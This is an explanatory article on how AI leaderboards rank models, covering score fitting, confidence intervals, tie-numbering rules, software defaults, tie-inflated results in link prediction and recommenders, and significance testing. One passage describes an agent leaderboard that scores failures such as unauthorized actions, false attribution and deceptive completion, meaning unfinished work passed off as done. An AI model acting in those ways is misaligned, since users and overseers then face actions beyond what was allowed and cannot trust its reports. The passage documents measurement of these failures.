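# Tied scores on AI leaderboards: how the ranking rule decides who is first, and what a rank can say about safety

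## What a position on an AI leaderboard is made of

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by a score. Some leaderboards take the score from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. Others base it on votes from people who compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. A much-cited leaderboard based on votes is Arena, which researchers from Berkeley and other universities opened in 2023 as a website called Chatbot Arena. It has since become a company. According to Arena (2026), its leaderboard for text conversations covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes on 22 November 2026.

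News reports and company announcements tend to quote a model's position, such as number 1, joint third or top ten. Before a model gets a position, it answers questions or is compared blind with other models, the results are converted into a score, which has some uncertainty, and the leaderboard sorts the scores. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon entered Arena's text leaderboard at the top in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, with 1526 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's results from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

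### From answers to a score

On a benchmark the raw data are right and wrong answers, and the simplest score is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. A model that answers 3,275 of 5,000 questions correctly scores 65.5%. Some organisations merge several benchmarks into an index. The testing company Artificial Analysis does this with nine evaluations, and in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) it announced on 28 October that Carbon led its index with 59 points. Carbon had the top score on four of the nine. (Claude Fable 5.2 has since overtaken it.)

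Arena ranks models by users' votes, not against an answer key, as *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) describes. A user types any question and sees answers from two models, whose names the site hides until after the vote. The user votes for the better answer, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one model seems better. If users pick the two models by name, Arena leaves their votes out of the public ranking. The votes record preferences, so a fluent wrong answer can win.

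The obvious next step would be to count wins. The trouble is that models meet different opponents, so a model that mostly faced weak ones would look better than it is. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses. A Bradley-Terry score is that estimated strength. The method assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two scores. On Arena's scale, with *d* for model A's score minus model B's, the formula is:

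chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

If two models have equal scores, each has an expected win rate of 50%. With a gap of 200 points, the higher-scoring model's expected win rate is 76%, according to notes on chess ratings from the University at Buffalo. With a gap of 10 points, which can be worth several places near the top of a leaderboard, it is 1 / (1 + 0.944), or 51.4%. In a thousand votes between those two models, the higher-scoring model would be expected to win about 514 and the other 486.

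The formula can also convert a win rate into a score gap. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, A's score should be about 70 points higher. If B also wins 60% against C, A should be about 141 points above C, and the formula predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, even if no one has ever compared the two. This is how a few thousand votes can place a new model among hundreds of others. It also means the score assumes that one number per model is enough to predict every pairing.

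To find the scores, a program searches for the set of numbers under which the recorded votes would have been most probable. A tied vote counts as half a win and half a loss. The order of the votes makes no difference, and here the method departs from Elo, the chess rating system that Arena used until late 2023. Elo updates a rating after every game and gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for a player who improves. Arena's reasoning was that most models stay fixed after release, so every vote should count the same whenever it came in. (Press reports still call the scores "ELO".)

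The fit can also remove known distortions. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it converts into comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these chats tended to favour the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and corrects for them.

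As a last step, Arena multiplies the fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1000, a cosmetic change that puts the scores in the range familiar from chess. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful. In mid-November, Carbon scored 1526 and its nearest rival, an older Google model called Gemini 4 Argon, scored 1522. With a four-point lead, Carbon is expected to win 50.6% of the votes between them, a difference nobody would notice by using the two models side by side.

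### How far off a score can be

A benchmark contains some questions and not others, and a different selection would have produced a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this precise by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The thing worth knowing is the accuracy a model would have on the whole pool. The standard error measures how far the observed score typically falls from that value. For right-or-wrong questions, with accuracy *p* on *n* questions, it is:

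standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Miller uses the example of an invented model that scores 65.5% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark with 5,000 questions. The formula gives a standard error of √(0.655 × 0.345 / 5,000), or about 0.7 percentage points.

A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range around the score within which the true value plausibly lies. The usual level is 95%, and the interval is usually calculated as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the invented model, that is roughly 64.2% to 66.8%. The 95% means that if we drew fresh questions many times and built an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, halving the interval takes four times as many questions. On a benchmark of 200 questions, the same 65.5% score would have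 a margin of more than six points either way.

Votes are a sample as well, so Arena's scores also have intervals. One way to estimate them is the bootstrap, which involves drawing votes at random from the recorded ones, refitting the scores, and repeating this many times to see how much each score moves. Arena, then called LMArena, published leaderboard code that uses a much faster direct formula instead. The leaderboard shows the result as a ± beside the score. These were the top four in mid-November, with scores, margins and vote counts from Arena and model names from IT之家. The word in brackets is the setting for how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

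| Position | Model | Score | Interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1526 ± 10 | 1516–1536 | 4,273 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1522 ± 5 | 1517–1527 | 20,779 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ± 6 | 1505–1517 | 12,696 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 6 | 1501–1513 | 15,793 |

Argon had almost five times as many votes as Carbon and half the margin of error, which is about what we would expect because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. Argon's whole interval fits inside Carbon's, so the votes are compatible with Carbon being considerably better or Argon being slightly ahead.

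An interval of this kind accounts only for chance variation in the sample. It does not show whether Arena's voters ask the kinds of questions a particular buyer cares about, or whether the benchmark's questions had leaked into a model's training data.

### Exact ties and statistical ties

Two models are in an exact tie when their recorded scores are the same. This happens easily on a benchmark. With 200 questions, accuracy can only move in steps of half a percentage point, so two good models may well get the same score. A Bradley-Terry score can take any value, so exact ties between such scores are very unlikely, although rounding can make them seem common. On 22 November, Arena's page showed Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both at 1,512, in third and fourth place. Arena sorts by score, so presumably the digits after the decimal point decided the order. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena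 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reported that Google had taken the top three places, but third place depended on a difference too small to appear on the page.

In a statistical tie, by contrast, two models' scores differ by less than the data can resolve. Carbon and Argon in the table, for example, have different scores but too few votes to show which model people prefer.

This is normal at the top of a leaderboard, partly because several companies have models of similar strength and each keeps several versions listed. In the mid-November week, Anthropic held five of the top eight places, and six points separated the best of the five from the worst. A week later, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) for 16 to 22 November showed places 7 to 10 within two points of each other, while margins in that part of the table were about three to five points.

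The other reason is that the models that take over first place are usually new, and new models have few votes and therefore wide intervals. Suppose that only direct votes between Carbon and Argon counted, and that every vote picked a winner. It would take about 29,000 votes for an expected split of 50.6 to 49.4 to exceed the margin of error. Carbon had 4,273 votes against all its opponents combined. First and tenth place were only 29 points apart that week, which gives the leader about 54% of the votes between them.

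### The two choices behind every position

Sorting the scores is mechanical. Turning the sorted list into positions takes two decisions, and the data make neither of them.

The first decision is which models count as tied. A leaderboard can treat two models as tied only when their scores are identical, or when their intervals overlap, or it can run some other test on the difference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Arena as using the overlap rule. The second decision is how to number the tied models. They can share the best position they jointly occupy, the worst, or the average, or they can receive separate numbers by some further rule.

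In mid-November, Arena and IT之家 used the same votes but reported different positions. Arena gives each model its own rank by score and shows the uncertainty in a separate range, so it ranked Carbon first and Argon second. IT之家 wrote that Carbon had taken the top spot and, in the same sentence, that the two were joint first within the margin of error. If a ranking treated the two models as tied but gave both the worse of their two positions, both would be second and no model would be first.

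IT之家 also included only two models in the tie, and it is not obvious why. Its footnote counts any gap within the margin of error as a tie. Carbon and Muse Wonder were 15 points apart and their margins of error add up to 16, so Muse Wonder was also tied with Carbon if overlapping ranges count as a tie.

That third model exposes a problem that no numbering rule can fix. Every such rule assumes that ties sort the models into separate groups, with each group sharing one position. Exact ties do this, because if A has the same score as B, and B the same as C, then A has the same score as C. Statistical ties don't always. In the table, Carbon's interval overlaps Muse Wonder's, and Muse Wonder's overlaps that of Claude Opus 5.5, but Carbon's lowest value is 1516 and Opus 5.5's highest is 1513. Muse Wonder is therefore tied with a model above it and a model below it that are not tied with each other.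 The intervals don't determine whether it belongs with the leaders or with the next group down, but a leaderboard that prints shared positions has to put it in one of them.

All this matters most for a first-place claim, a statement that a named model, or a company's model, is number one on a leaderboard. For example, Arena's page of 22 November 2026 put Gemini 4 Carbon first on the text leaderboard with 1,527 points, "7 points above rank 2". A 7-point lead corresponds to Carbon getting 51.0% of the votes between the two models. The second model was again Argon, also from Google, so "Google is first" is easier to defend than "Carbon is first", because it holds even if the two models are tied.

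Safety claims can take the same form. On 8 October 2026, Arena launched an Alignment Index, a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools as well as answering questions. It uses real sessions to score failures such as unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion (presumably, passing off unfinished work as done). Someone could use it to claim that "X is number one on the Alignment Index, so X is the safest agent to use." The first half of that claim depends on the same two choices as Carbon's first-place claim. The second half needs evidence about what the index measures, which no ranking rule can supply.

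## Numbering tied models: five rules and what each does to first place

A leaderboard needs a rule for numbering tied models, and five are in common use. All five give the same positions when every score is different, so the choice matters only when models tie. The examples below use exact ties, because noisy scores first require a decision about which models count as tied.

For any model, let *a* be the number of models with a higher score, and *t* the number with the same score, including itself. A group of tied models takes up places *a* + 1 to *a* + *t*, and the rules differ in how they assign those places. The last column shows four models, with two tied at the top.

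| Rule | Position of a model | Two tied at the top of four |
|---|---|---|
| Standard competition | *a* + 1 | 1, 1, 3, 4 |
| Modified competition | *a* + *t* | 2, 2, 3, 4 |
| Dense | 1 + the number of different scores above it | 1, 1, 2, 3 |
| Ordinal | one of the places from *a* + 1 to *a* + *t*, by some further rule | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Fractional | *a* + (*t* + 1)/2 | 1.5, 1.5, 3, 4 |

Standard competition ranking keeps the ordinary meaning of a position, so "third" means that exactly two models did better. R Documentation's *Sample Ranks*, the manual page for the statistics language's ranking function, calls it "the typical sports ranking". Olympic officials use it when they award two gold medals and no silver. Rank (upper bound), which allows for uncertainty, works the same way but counts only the models whose whole interval lies above this model's.

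Modified competition ranking gives each model a rank equal to the number of models that scored at least as well, including itself. A model comes third only if it beats all but two of its opponents outright, and first only if it beats all of them. Companies have little reason to like this rule, but it is a good one for a sceptical reader to apply because a tie can't improve a model's rank.

Dense ranking numbers the distinct scores, so a model with the second-best score is ranked second, however many models share the best one. This suits a reader who wants to sort models into grades, but it hides how many models are tied at the top. If ten models tie for first, the next-best model is still ranked second.

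Ordinal ranking gives every model a different rank, so it needs a way to break ties. A sensible tie-break, such as putting the cheaper model first, adds some information, while alphabetical order or the order of rows in a file adds none. Readers can't tell from the rank alone which kind was used.

Fractional ranking gives each tied model the average of the places the group takes up, so two models tied for first each rank 1.5. This keeps the total fixed, and the ranks of four models always add up to 10, with or without ties. In the example, the total is 9 under standard competition ranking, 11 under modified and 7 under dense. Many statistical tests work on ranks and rely on that fixed total.

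### "First", "second only to" and "top three"

Suppose four models, A, B, C and D, are ranked, and A and B are tied for the top score. Under standard competition or dense ranking, A and B are both first, so a company that calls its model "first" rather than "joint first" misleads its readers. Modified competition ranking puts neither model first. Ordinal ranking uses a tie-break to put one of them first. The statement "no model scored higher than A" is true under all five rules, so it is safer to write.

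"Second only to" implies that exactly one model has a higher score. Only standard competition ranking guarantees this for every model in second place. Suppose A and B tie for the top score and C comes next. Dense ranking puts C second, with two models ahead of it. Modified competition ranking puts A and B both second, with no model ahead of them. Ordinal ranking can make B "second only to A" even though their scores are identical.

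A tie at the edge of the top three causes the same trouble as a tie for first. Google's sweep of Arena's top three, for example, depended on Gemini 4 Neon ranking just ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder, although both scores rounded to 1,512. If Arena had ranked the rounded scores, *a* and *t* would both be 2 for these two models. Standard competition and dense ranking would place both third, so the top three would contain four models, including Meta's. Modified competition ranking would place both fourth, and fractional ranking would place both at 3.5, so under either rule the top three would contain only two models.

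More generally, if a table has at least *k* models, standard competition ranking never puts fewer than *k* of them in the top *k*, and modified competition ranking never puts more. Dense ranking can put many more than *k* there. In the four-model example, it puts D in the top three even though every other model beat it.

### What the software does by default

Programmers who build leaderboards often accept a ranking function's default rule instead of choosing one. In statistics packages, the default is mostly fractional ranking. R Documentation gives "average" as the default, and Kent State University's *SPSS Tutorials* describe the same default in SPSS, a statistics program common in the social sciences. The manual page for *Series.rank*, the ranking function in pandas, a widely used Python library for data tables, also gives "average" as the default.

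SQL has no default ranking rule, so the programmer has to pick among separate functions, which PostgreSQL's *Window Functions* lists. RANK leaves gaps after a tie, while DENSE_RANK doesn't. In the example in Microsoft's *RANK (Transact-SQL)*, two salespeople tie for the highest sales and both rank first, and the next person ranks third. With the same sales figures in Microsoft's *DENSE_RANK (Transact-SQL)*, the next person ranks second. ROW_NUMBER gives every row its own number, and the order within a tie is random, according to Yugabyte's database manual page *row_number(), rank() and dense_rank()*.

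| Rule | R | SPSS | pandas | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard competition | min | Low | min | RANK |
| Modified competition | max | High | max | no ranking function |
| Dense | no option | Sequential | dense | DENSE_RANK |
| Ordinal | first, last, random | no option | first | ROW_NUMBER |
| Fractional | average (default) | Mean (default) | average (default) | no ranking function |

SQL has no dedicated function for modified competition ranking, but PostgreSQL's CUME_DIST function can be used to calculate it. CUME_DIST returns the share of rows that come before the current row or tie with it. If the best score comes first, multiplying that share by the number of rows gives the rank, *a* + *t*.

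The table assumes that rank 1 goes to the highest score, but R, SPSS and pandas all start from the lowest by default (in pandas, the setting is "ascending=True"). Someone who forgets this will notice quickly, because the worst model comes first, but reversing the ranks afterward can change how ties are handled. For scores of 90, 90, 80 and 70, the "min" option counts up from the lowest score and gives 3, 3, 2 and 1. Subtracting each rank from 5 gives 2, 2, 3 and 4, which is modified competition ranking rather than the sports rule the programmer wanted. Telling the function to rank from the highest score avoids this.

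### Why averages over benchmarks raise the stakes

In a single list, readers can usually see that two scores are equal and adjust for the numbering. They can't make that adjustment once a leaderboard has averaged each model's ranks over several benchmarks, because the average doesn't show which scores were tied.

Suppose five models take four benchmarks. On one benchmark, model X ties with three others for first place and model Y comes last. On each of the other three benchmarks, Y is first and X is second, with no ties. A lower mean rank is better.

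| Rule | X's ranks | X's mean | Y's ranks | Y's mean | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard competition | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1.75 | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 2.00 | X |
| Modified competition | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 2.50 | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 2.00 | Y |
| Dense | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1.75 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.25 | Y |
| Ordinal | 1 to 4, then 2, 2, 2 | 1.75 to 2.50 | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 2.00 | depends on the tie-break |
| Fractional | 2.5, 2, 2, 2 | 2.125 | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 2.00 | Y |

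The models' answers and scores stay the same from row to row. X wins under standard competition ranking because a first place shared with three others counts as much as an outright win. Ordinal ranking is worse in a way, because the result can depend on the models' names. If the four tied models are listed alphabetically, X wins the leaderboard if its name comes first of the four, draws with Y if it comes second, and loses otherwise.

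Dense ranking puts Y half a place ahead. Four models beat Y on the tied benchmark, but they share one score, so Y comes second there, only one place behind them. The lowest possible position under this rule equals the number of different scores, so a benchmark with many ties has less influence on the average. Someone may want this, because such a benchmark separates the models poorly, but it should be a deliberate choice. A person who picked dense ranking because it leaves no gaps probably didn't consider this effect.

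Fractional ranking seems the best default for averaging ranks across benchmarks. With five models, the ranks on every benchmark then add up to 15, whereas on the tied benchmark they add up to only 9 under standard competition ranking and 21 under modified competition ranking. X's fractional mean of 2.125 is also the mean rank it would get on average if the tie were broken at random.

Fractional ranking doesn't fix the other weaknesses of averaging ranks. Suppose the tied benchmark has 200 questions and Y answered one fewer correctly than the other four models. That one question puts Y four places behind the tied models under standard competition ranking, and two and a half places behind under fractional ranking. On another benchmark, X could score 20 percentage points below Y and rank only one place lower.

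The outcome can also depend on a model that isn't in contention. If a sixth model is added that beats only Y on the tied benchmark and trails both X and Y on the other three, Y's rank on the tied benchmark drops from 5 to 6 and its mean rank rises to 2.25, so X now wins under fractional ranking as well. This could plausibly happen on a leaderboard where companies list several versions of the same model.

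### Win rates and Borda counts

Some leaderboards avoid printing mean ranks and report a win rate instead. HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University, made the mean win rate well known. On each benchmark, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats, and the mean win rate is the average over benchmarks. With *n* models and a rank of *r*, the formula for one benchmark is:

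win rate = (*n* − *r*) / (*n* − 1)

So the win rate is another form of rank, and it still depends on the numbering rule. If a tie counts as no win, *r* is the modified competition rank. If it counts as half a win, *r* is the fractional rank, and if it counts as a full win, *r* is the standard competition rank. In the example with five models, Y's mean win rate is 75% however ties are counted. X's is 62.5% if a tie is no win, 71.9% if it is half a win and 81.3% if it is a full win, so X overtakes Y only in the last case.

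Taken literally, "beats" means that a tie doesn't count as a win. At least some versions of HELM's public code instead sort the models by score and use each model's place in the sorted list as its number of wins. This is ordinal ranking, so when scores are equal, the order of the rows determines which model gets the extra wins. X would end up anywhere from 62.5% to 81.3%.

A Borda count is a voting method that can rank models by treating each benchmark as a ballot. A model gets one point for every model it beats on each benchmark, and its points are added up across benchmarks. MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into lists of numbers for use in search, orders its entries this way. Its code has used average ranks, which give a model half a point for each model it ties with. X would have 11.5 points and Y 12. When every model has a score on every benchmark, a Borda count with half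 points always produces the same order as a mean win rate with half wins, because one is a multiple of the other. Arena also counts a tied vote as half a win for each model.

The choice of rule matters most where exact ties are common: on small question sets, on benchmarks where several models get everything right, and wherever someone rounds the scores before ranking them.

### How ties inflated results in link prediction

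Researchers who work on knowledge graphs learned this the hard way. A knowledge graph is a database of three-part facts, such as (Paris, capital of, France), and link prediction is the task of filling in a missing part. To test a system, researchers hide the answer, have the system score every entity in the database as a candidate, and record the rank of the right one. They usually summarize the results over thousands of test facts as the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of 1 divided by the rank. A system that always ranks the right answer first gets an MRR of 1, and one that always ranks it second gets 0.5.

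By 2019 some new neural networks showed very large gains on one standard test set, FB15k-237, but not on others. CapsE had an MRR of 0.523 there, 61% above an established system, ConvE, but was slightly behind ConvE on a second test set. Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019), in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, found very large ties in the raw scores. For one test fact, ConvKB, another of the new systems, gave 8,520 of 14,541 wrong candidates exactly the same score as the right answer. On average, 125 candidates tied with the right answer in ConvKB and 197 in CapsE, compared with about 0.002 in ConvE.

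The ties in ConvKB and CapsE came from a step, used in many neural networks, that turns every negative number into zero. About nine in ten of the values passing through that step became zero, so the rest of the network received the same values for different candidates and gave them the same score.

The evaluation code then did the damage. It put the right answer at the front of the list and sorted in a way that left equal scores in their original order, so the right answer won every tie. A system that gave every candidate the same score would have had a perfect result. Sun and colleagues reran the systems with the right answer at the front of the list, at a random place and at the end. These are the MRRs on FB15k-237:

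| System | Right answer first | At random | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsE | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |
| ConvKB | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| TuckER | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| RotatE | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| ConvE | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.324 |

CapsE goes from first to last in this table when the tie-break stops favouring it. But ties don't explain every inflated result of the time. A bug had leaked test facts into a sixth system, KBAT, whose score fell from a reported 0.518 to 0.157. KBAT scored the same wherever the right answer started in the list, so tie-breaking didn't cause the inflation.

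Sun and colleagues recommended random placement because a user who faces several equally scored candidates can only pick one at random. Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction Methods*, preferred a rule that gives the same result on every run. They sorted the field's code by how it handled ties and named the rules "optimistic" (*a* + 1), "pessimistic" (*a* + *t*), "realistic" (the average of the two) and "non-deterministic" (whatever the sorting program produces). Of the works they cite, eight used the optimistic rank, two the pessimistic, three the realistic and fourteen the non-deterministic. The papers usually didn't mention the rule, so a reader had to find it in the code.

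Berrendorf and colleagues proposed the realistic rank, which is fractional ranking. PyKEEN's *Understanding the Evaluation*, part of the manual for a popular software library in the field, now advises researchers who report a single figure to use the realistic rank. The library also computes the optimistic and pessimistic ranks, and a wide gap between them is a sign that a system gives many candidates equal scores. Anyone can run the same check on a leaderboard by comparing *a* + 1 with *a* + *t* for a model.

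The field never settled on one rule. *MLMLM* (2020) and *GLIDR* (2025) break ties at random. *Scalable Feature Learning on Huge Knowledge Graphs for Downstream Machine Learning* (2025) reports realistic ranks. *Type-Less yet Type-Aware Inductive Link Prediction with Pretrained Language Models* (2025) gives the right answer the worst rank in its tie, arguing that random tie-breaking can overstate performance. *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (2026) defines rank as one plus the number of candidates with a strictly higher score, which is again the optimistic rank. That definition does no harm when a system rarely produces ties, but a reader can't tell from the formula alone whether ties are rare.

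The same fault turned up this year in recommender systems, which suggest products or films. A common test of these systems also mixes one item the user chose with others and checks where it ranks. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a simple scoring method on 30,000 test cases from Amazon's beauty products, changing only the tie-break. With the right item stored first, the method scored 0.85 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing the right item near the top of the first ten. It scored 0.17 when the tie-break ignored storage order.

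Guo and colleagues also show a limit of fractional ranking. If all 31 candidates tie, a random order puts the right item in the top ten in 10 cases out of 31, or 32%. But its fractional rank is 16, so checking whether the rank is ten or better gives 0%. The remedy is to average the final measure over all the places the item could take, rather than averaging the places first.

Ma and Cheng (2026), in *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?*, did this for recent methods for recommending items to groups of people. On a set of film ratings, the published evaluation code ranked the right item first 93% of the time for DGGVAE, 74% for AlignGroup, 61% for ITR and 22% for ConsRec. With ties averaged, ConsRec stayed at 22%, while ITR fell to 14%, AlignGroup to 11% and DGGVAE to 6%, reversing the order of the four methods.

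The main cause was a step that scaled every score to between 0 and 1, where the computer's limited precision could make different scores identical. When Ma and Cheng removed that step and retrained the four affected methods, their results all fell between 21% and 23%. CubeRec, an older method that the new ones were supposed to improve on, was in the same range.

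## Deciding which models are tied

The five numbering rules apply once the ties are known. But most ties near the top of a leaderboard are statistical, so someone has to choose a test to separate real differences from noise. The tests below are ordered from crude to careful. A more careful test isn't always stricter, and the same two models can go from tied to different and back to tied as the method improves.

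### Overlapping intervals and the difference between scores

The crudest test counts two models as tied if their confidence intervals overlap. A reader can apply it by eye using only the numbers shown on a leaderboard, but it produces too many ties.

The standard alternative is to test the difference itself. A p-value is the chance that two equally good models would show a gap at least as large as the observed one, and a difference counts as statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. For two scores with independent errors, the standard error (SE) of the difference is:

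SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

The gap between two scores is significant if it exceeds 1.96 times the standard error of the difference. Each score's margin of error is also 1.96 standard errors, so for independent errors this threshold equals the square root of the sum of the squared margins. If two models each have a margin of ±6 points, the difference is significant above √(36 + 36), or about 8.5 points, but their intervals overlap until the gap passes 6 + 6 = 12 points. A gap of 10 points is therefore a tie under the overlap test and a significant difference under the significance test. Adding the margins would make sense if one score were too high by its full margin whenever the other was too low by its full margin, but independent errors rarely line up like that.

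*A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists this common mistake among the false readings of confidence intervals. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a rule of thumb for 95% intervals around independent averages. The p-value is about 0.01 when the intervals just touch, and about 0.05 when they overlap by half of one arm (the distance from the average to the end of its interval). In a simulation in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 95% intervals from two populations with the same average overlapped 99.5% of the time. They failed to overlap only 0.5% of the time, far below the 5% rate of false differences that a normal test allows. 84% intervals came closest to matching that test.

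In mid-November, the scores of Gemini 4 Carbon (±10) and Muse Wonder (±6) were 15 points apart, so their intervals barely overlapped. But the margin of error on the difference is √(10² + 6²), or about 11.7 points, so the difference is significant, with a p-value of about 0.01. This may be why IT之家 named only Carbon and Argon as joint first, although its footnote doesn't mention such a test.

The error lets a company whose model is a little behind use overlap to call itself "statistically tied for first", while a company with a modest but real lead doesn't get credit for it.

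The formula is only approximate for Arena because all the scores come from a single fit, so their errors are related. The exact version subtracts twice the covariance, which measures how much two errors move together, before taking the square root. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, get the covariances from Arena's public code. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that a ranking depends on relative comparisons, so the intervals should be for differences between models.

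### Paired tests on the same questions

On a benchmark, every model usually answers the same questions. A selection with many hard questions lowers all the scores together without changing their order, but the formula for independent scores still counts this shared variation as uncertainty about the gap between two models' scores.

A paired test avoids this by looking at each question separately. A question gets +1 if only model A answered it correctly, −1 if only model B did, and 0 if both were right or both wrong. With *m* for the mean of these values, *s* for their standard deviation and *n* for the number of questions, the test statistic is:

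*t* = *m* / (*s*/√*n*)

With many questions, a *t* beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose A answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and B answers 770. If the scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 1.84 percentage points. The three-point gap would be only 1.63 standard errors, and the models would be tied. But suppose both models were right on 740 questions and both wrong on 170, leaving 60 that only A got right and 30 that only B got right. Then *s* is 0.298, the standard error falls to 0.94 points, and *t* is 3.18, with a p-value of about 0.0015. Only the 90 questions on which the models differed help show which is better, and A was right on two-thirds of them.

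A paired test helps more when the models tend to get the same questions right. If B's chance of answering a question correctly didn't depend on whether A got it right, pairing would make no difference. In practice, models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so pairing can help a lot. But the test needs every model's result on every question, which a table of scores doesn't contain.

In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) use the paired test and recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test when the differences are far from a bell curve. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size instead of using their exact values, which makes it more robust but less likely to detect a real gap. They also show on the MMLU benchmark that which models are tied depends on what counts as one observation, such as a question or a whole subject.

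### Correcting for many comparisons

A test at the 5% level wrongly separates two equally good models one time in twenty. That is tolerable for one pair, but five models make 10 pairs, and ten independent tests of equally good models would produce at least one false difference 40% of the time. Arena's 427 models make 90,951 pairs.

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false difference in a whole set of tests. The simplest way to keep it at 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests and applies that limit to every p-value. The statistician Sture Holm published a better procedure in 1979. It gives the same protection, never finds fewer differences, and works however the tests depend on each other. For *K* tests, the steps are:

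1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*K*. If it is no larger than that, count the pair as different.
3. Compare the next with 0.05/(*K* − 1), the one after with 0.05/(*K* − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. That pair and all later pairs stay tied.

The limit can rise because each established difference leaves one fewer test that could go wrong.

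Suppose five models score 80.0 (A), 78.8 (B), 76.7 (C), 76.1 (D) and 70.0 (E), and the standard error of the difference between any two scores is one point.

| Step | Pair | Gap | p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | E with each of the others | 6.1 to 10.0 | under 0.00001 | 0.0050 to 0.0071 | different |
| 5 | A and D | 3.9 | 0.0001 | 0.0083 | different |
| 6 | A and C | 3.3 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | different |
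| 7 | B and D | 2.7 | 0.0069 | 0.0125 | different |
| 8 | B and C | 2.1 | 0.0357 | 0.0167 | tied; stop |
| – | A and B | 1.2 | 0.23 | – | tied |
| – | C and D | 0.6 | 0.55 | – | tied |

Without any correction, B and C would count as different. With Bonferroni's limit of 0.005 throughout, B and D would be tied as well.

Holm's procedure is particularly useful on long leaderboards. Suppose someone tests the top model against 426 others, and 420 of them are far behind. Those 420 comparisons come out significant in the early steps, so the limit for the smallest remaining p-value is 0.05/6, or 0.0083. Under Bonferroni the limit would be about 0.0001, and adding hundreds of weak models to the table would make it harder to show that the leader is better than its close rivals.

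### Gaps too small to matter

The opposite problem is that, with enough questions or votes, almost any gap becomes statistically significant, even one as small as Carbon's four-point lead over Argon.

An indifference margin deals with this. It is the largest gap that the person doing the ranking considers unimportant, and the test then checks whether the difference exceeds the margin instead of whether it exceeds zero. With *δ* for the margin, the paired test becomes:

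*t* = (*m* − *δ*) / (*s*/√*n*)

With a two-point margin in the five-model example, A's 3.9-point lead over D is only 1.9 standard errors above the margin, which is too little to separate them after Holm's correction. A, B, C and D are all tied, and only E is behind. When Neuhof and Benjamini used the same two-point margin on MMLU, models whose positions had been clearly separate got overlapping ones.

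The right margin depends on the use, so a hospital and a games company might reasonably disagree about whether a two-point difference matters. The timing of the choice matters more, because someone who sets the margin after looking at the table can often let a favoured model into the tie or keep a rival out. Neuhof and Benjamini advise setting it in advance from knowledge of the field. If the margin has to come from the scores, they recommend splitting the data or the error allowance so that the choice doesn't distort the test.

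When a ranking rule uses a margin, a tie means the data haven't shown a difference larger than that margin. Showing that two models are practically equal requires a different kind of test.

### When ties don't form groups

When ties were decided by overlapping intervals, Muse Wonder was tied with two models that weren't tied with each other. A better test doesn't remove this problem. In the example without a margin, A is tied with B and B is tied with C, but A beats C. Someone has to decide where each group of tied models begins and ends before any of the five numbering rules can be applied.

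Another real case appears in the score intervals that Neuhof and Benjamini calculated from a set of Arena votes on models from 2025. OpenAI's o3 had an interval from 1076 to 1089, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1068 to 1088, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1058 to 1070. The preview's interval overlaps both others, but o3's lies entirely above Flash's, and this pattern remains after Holm's correction.

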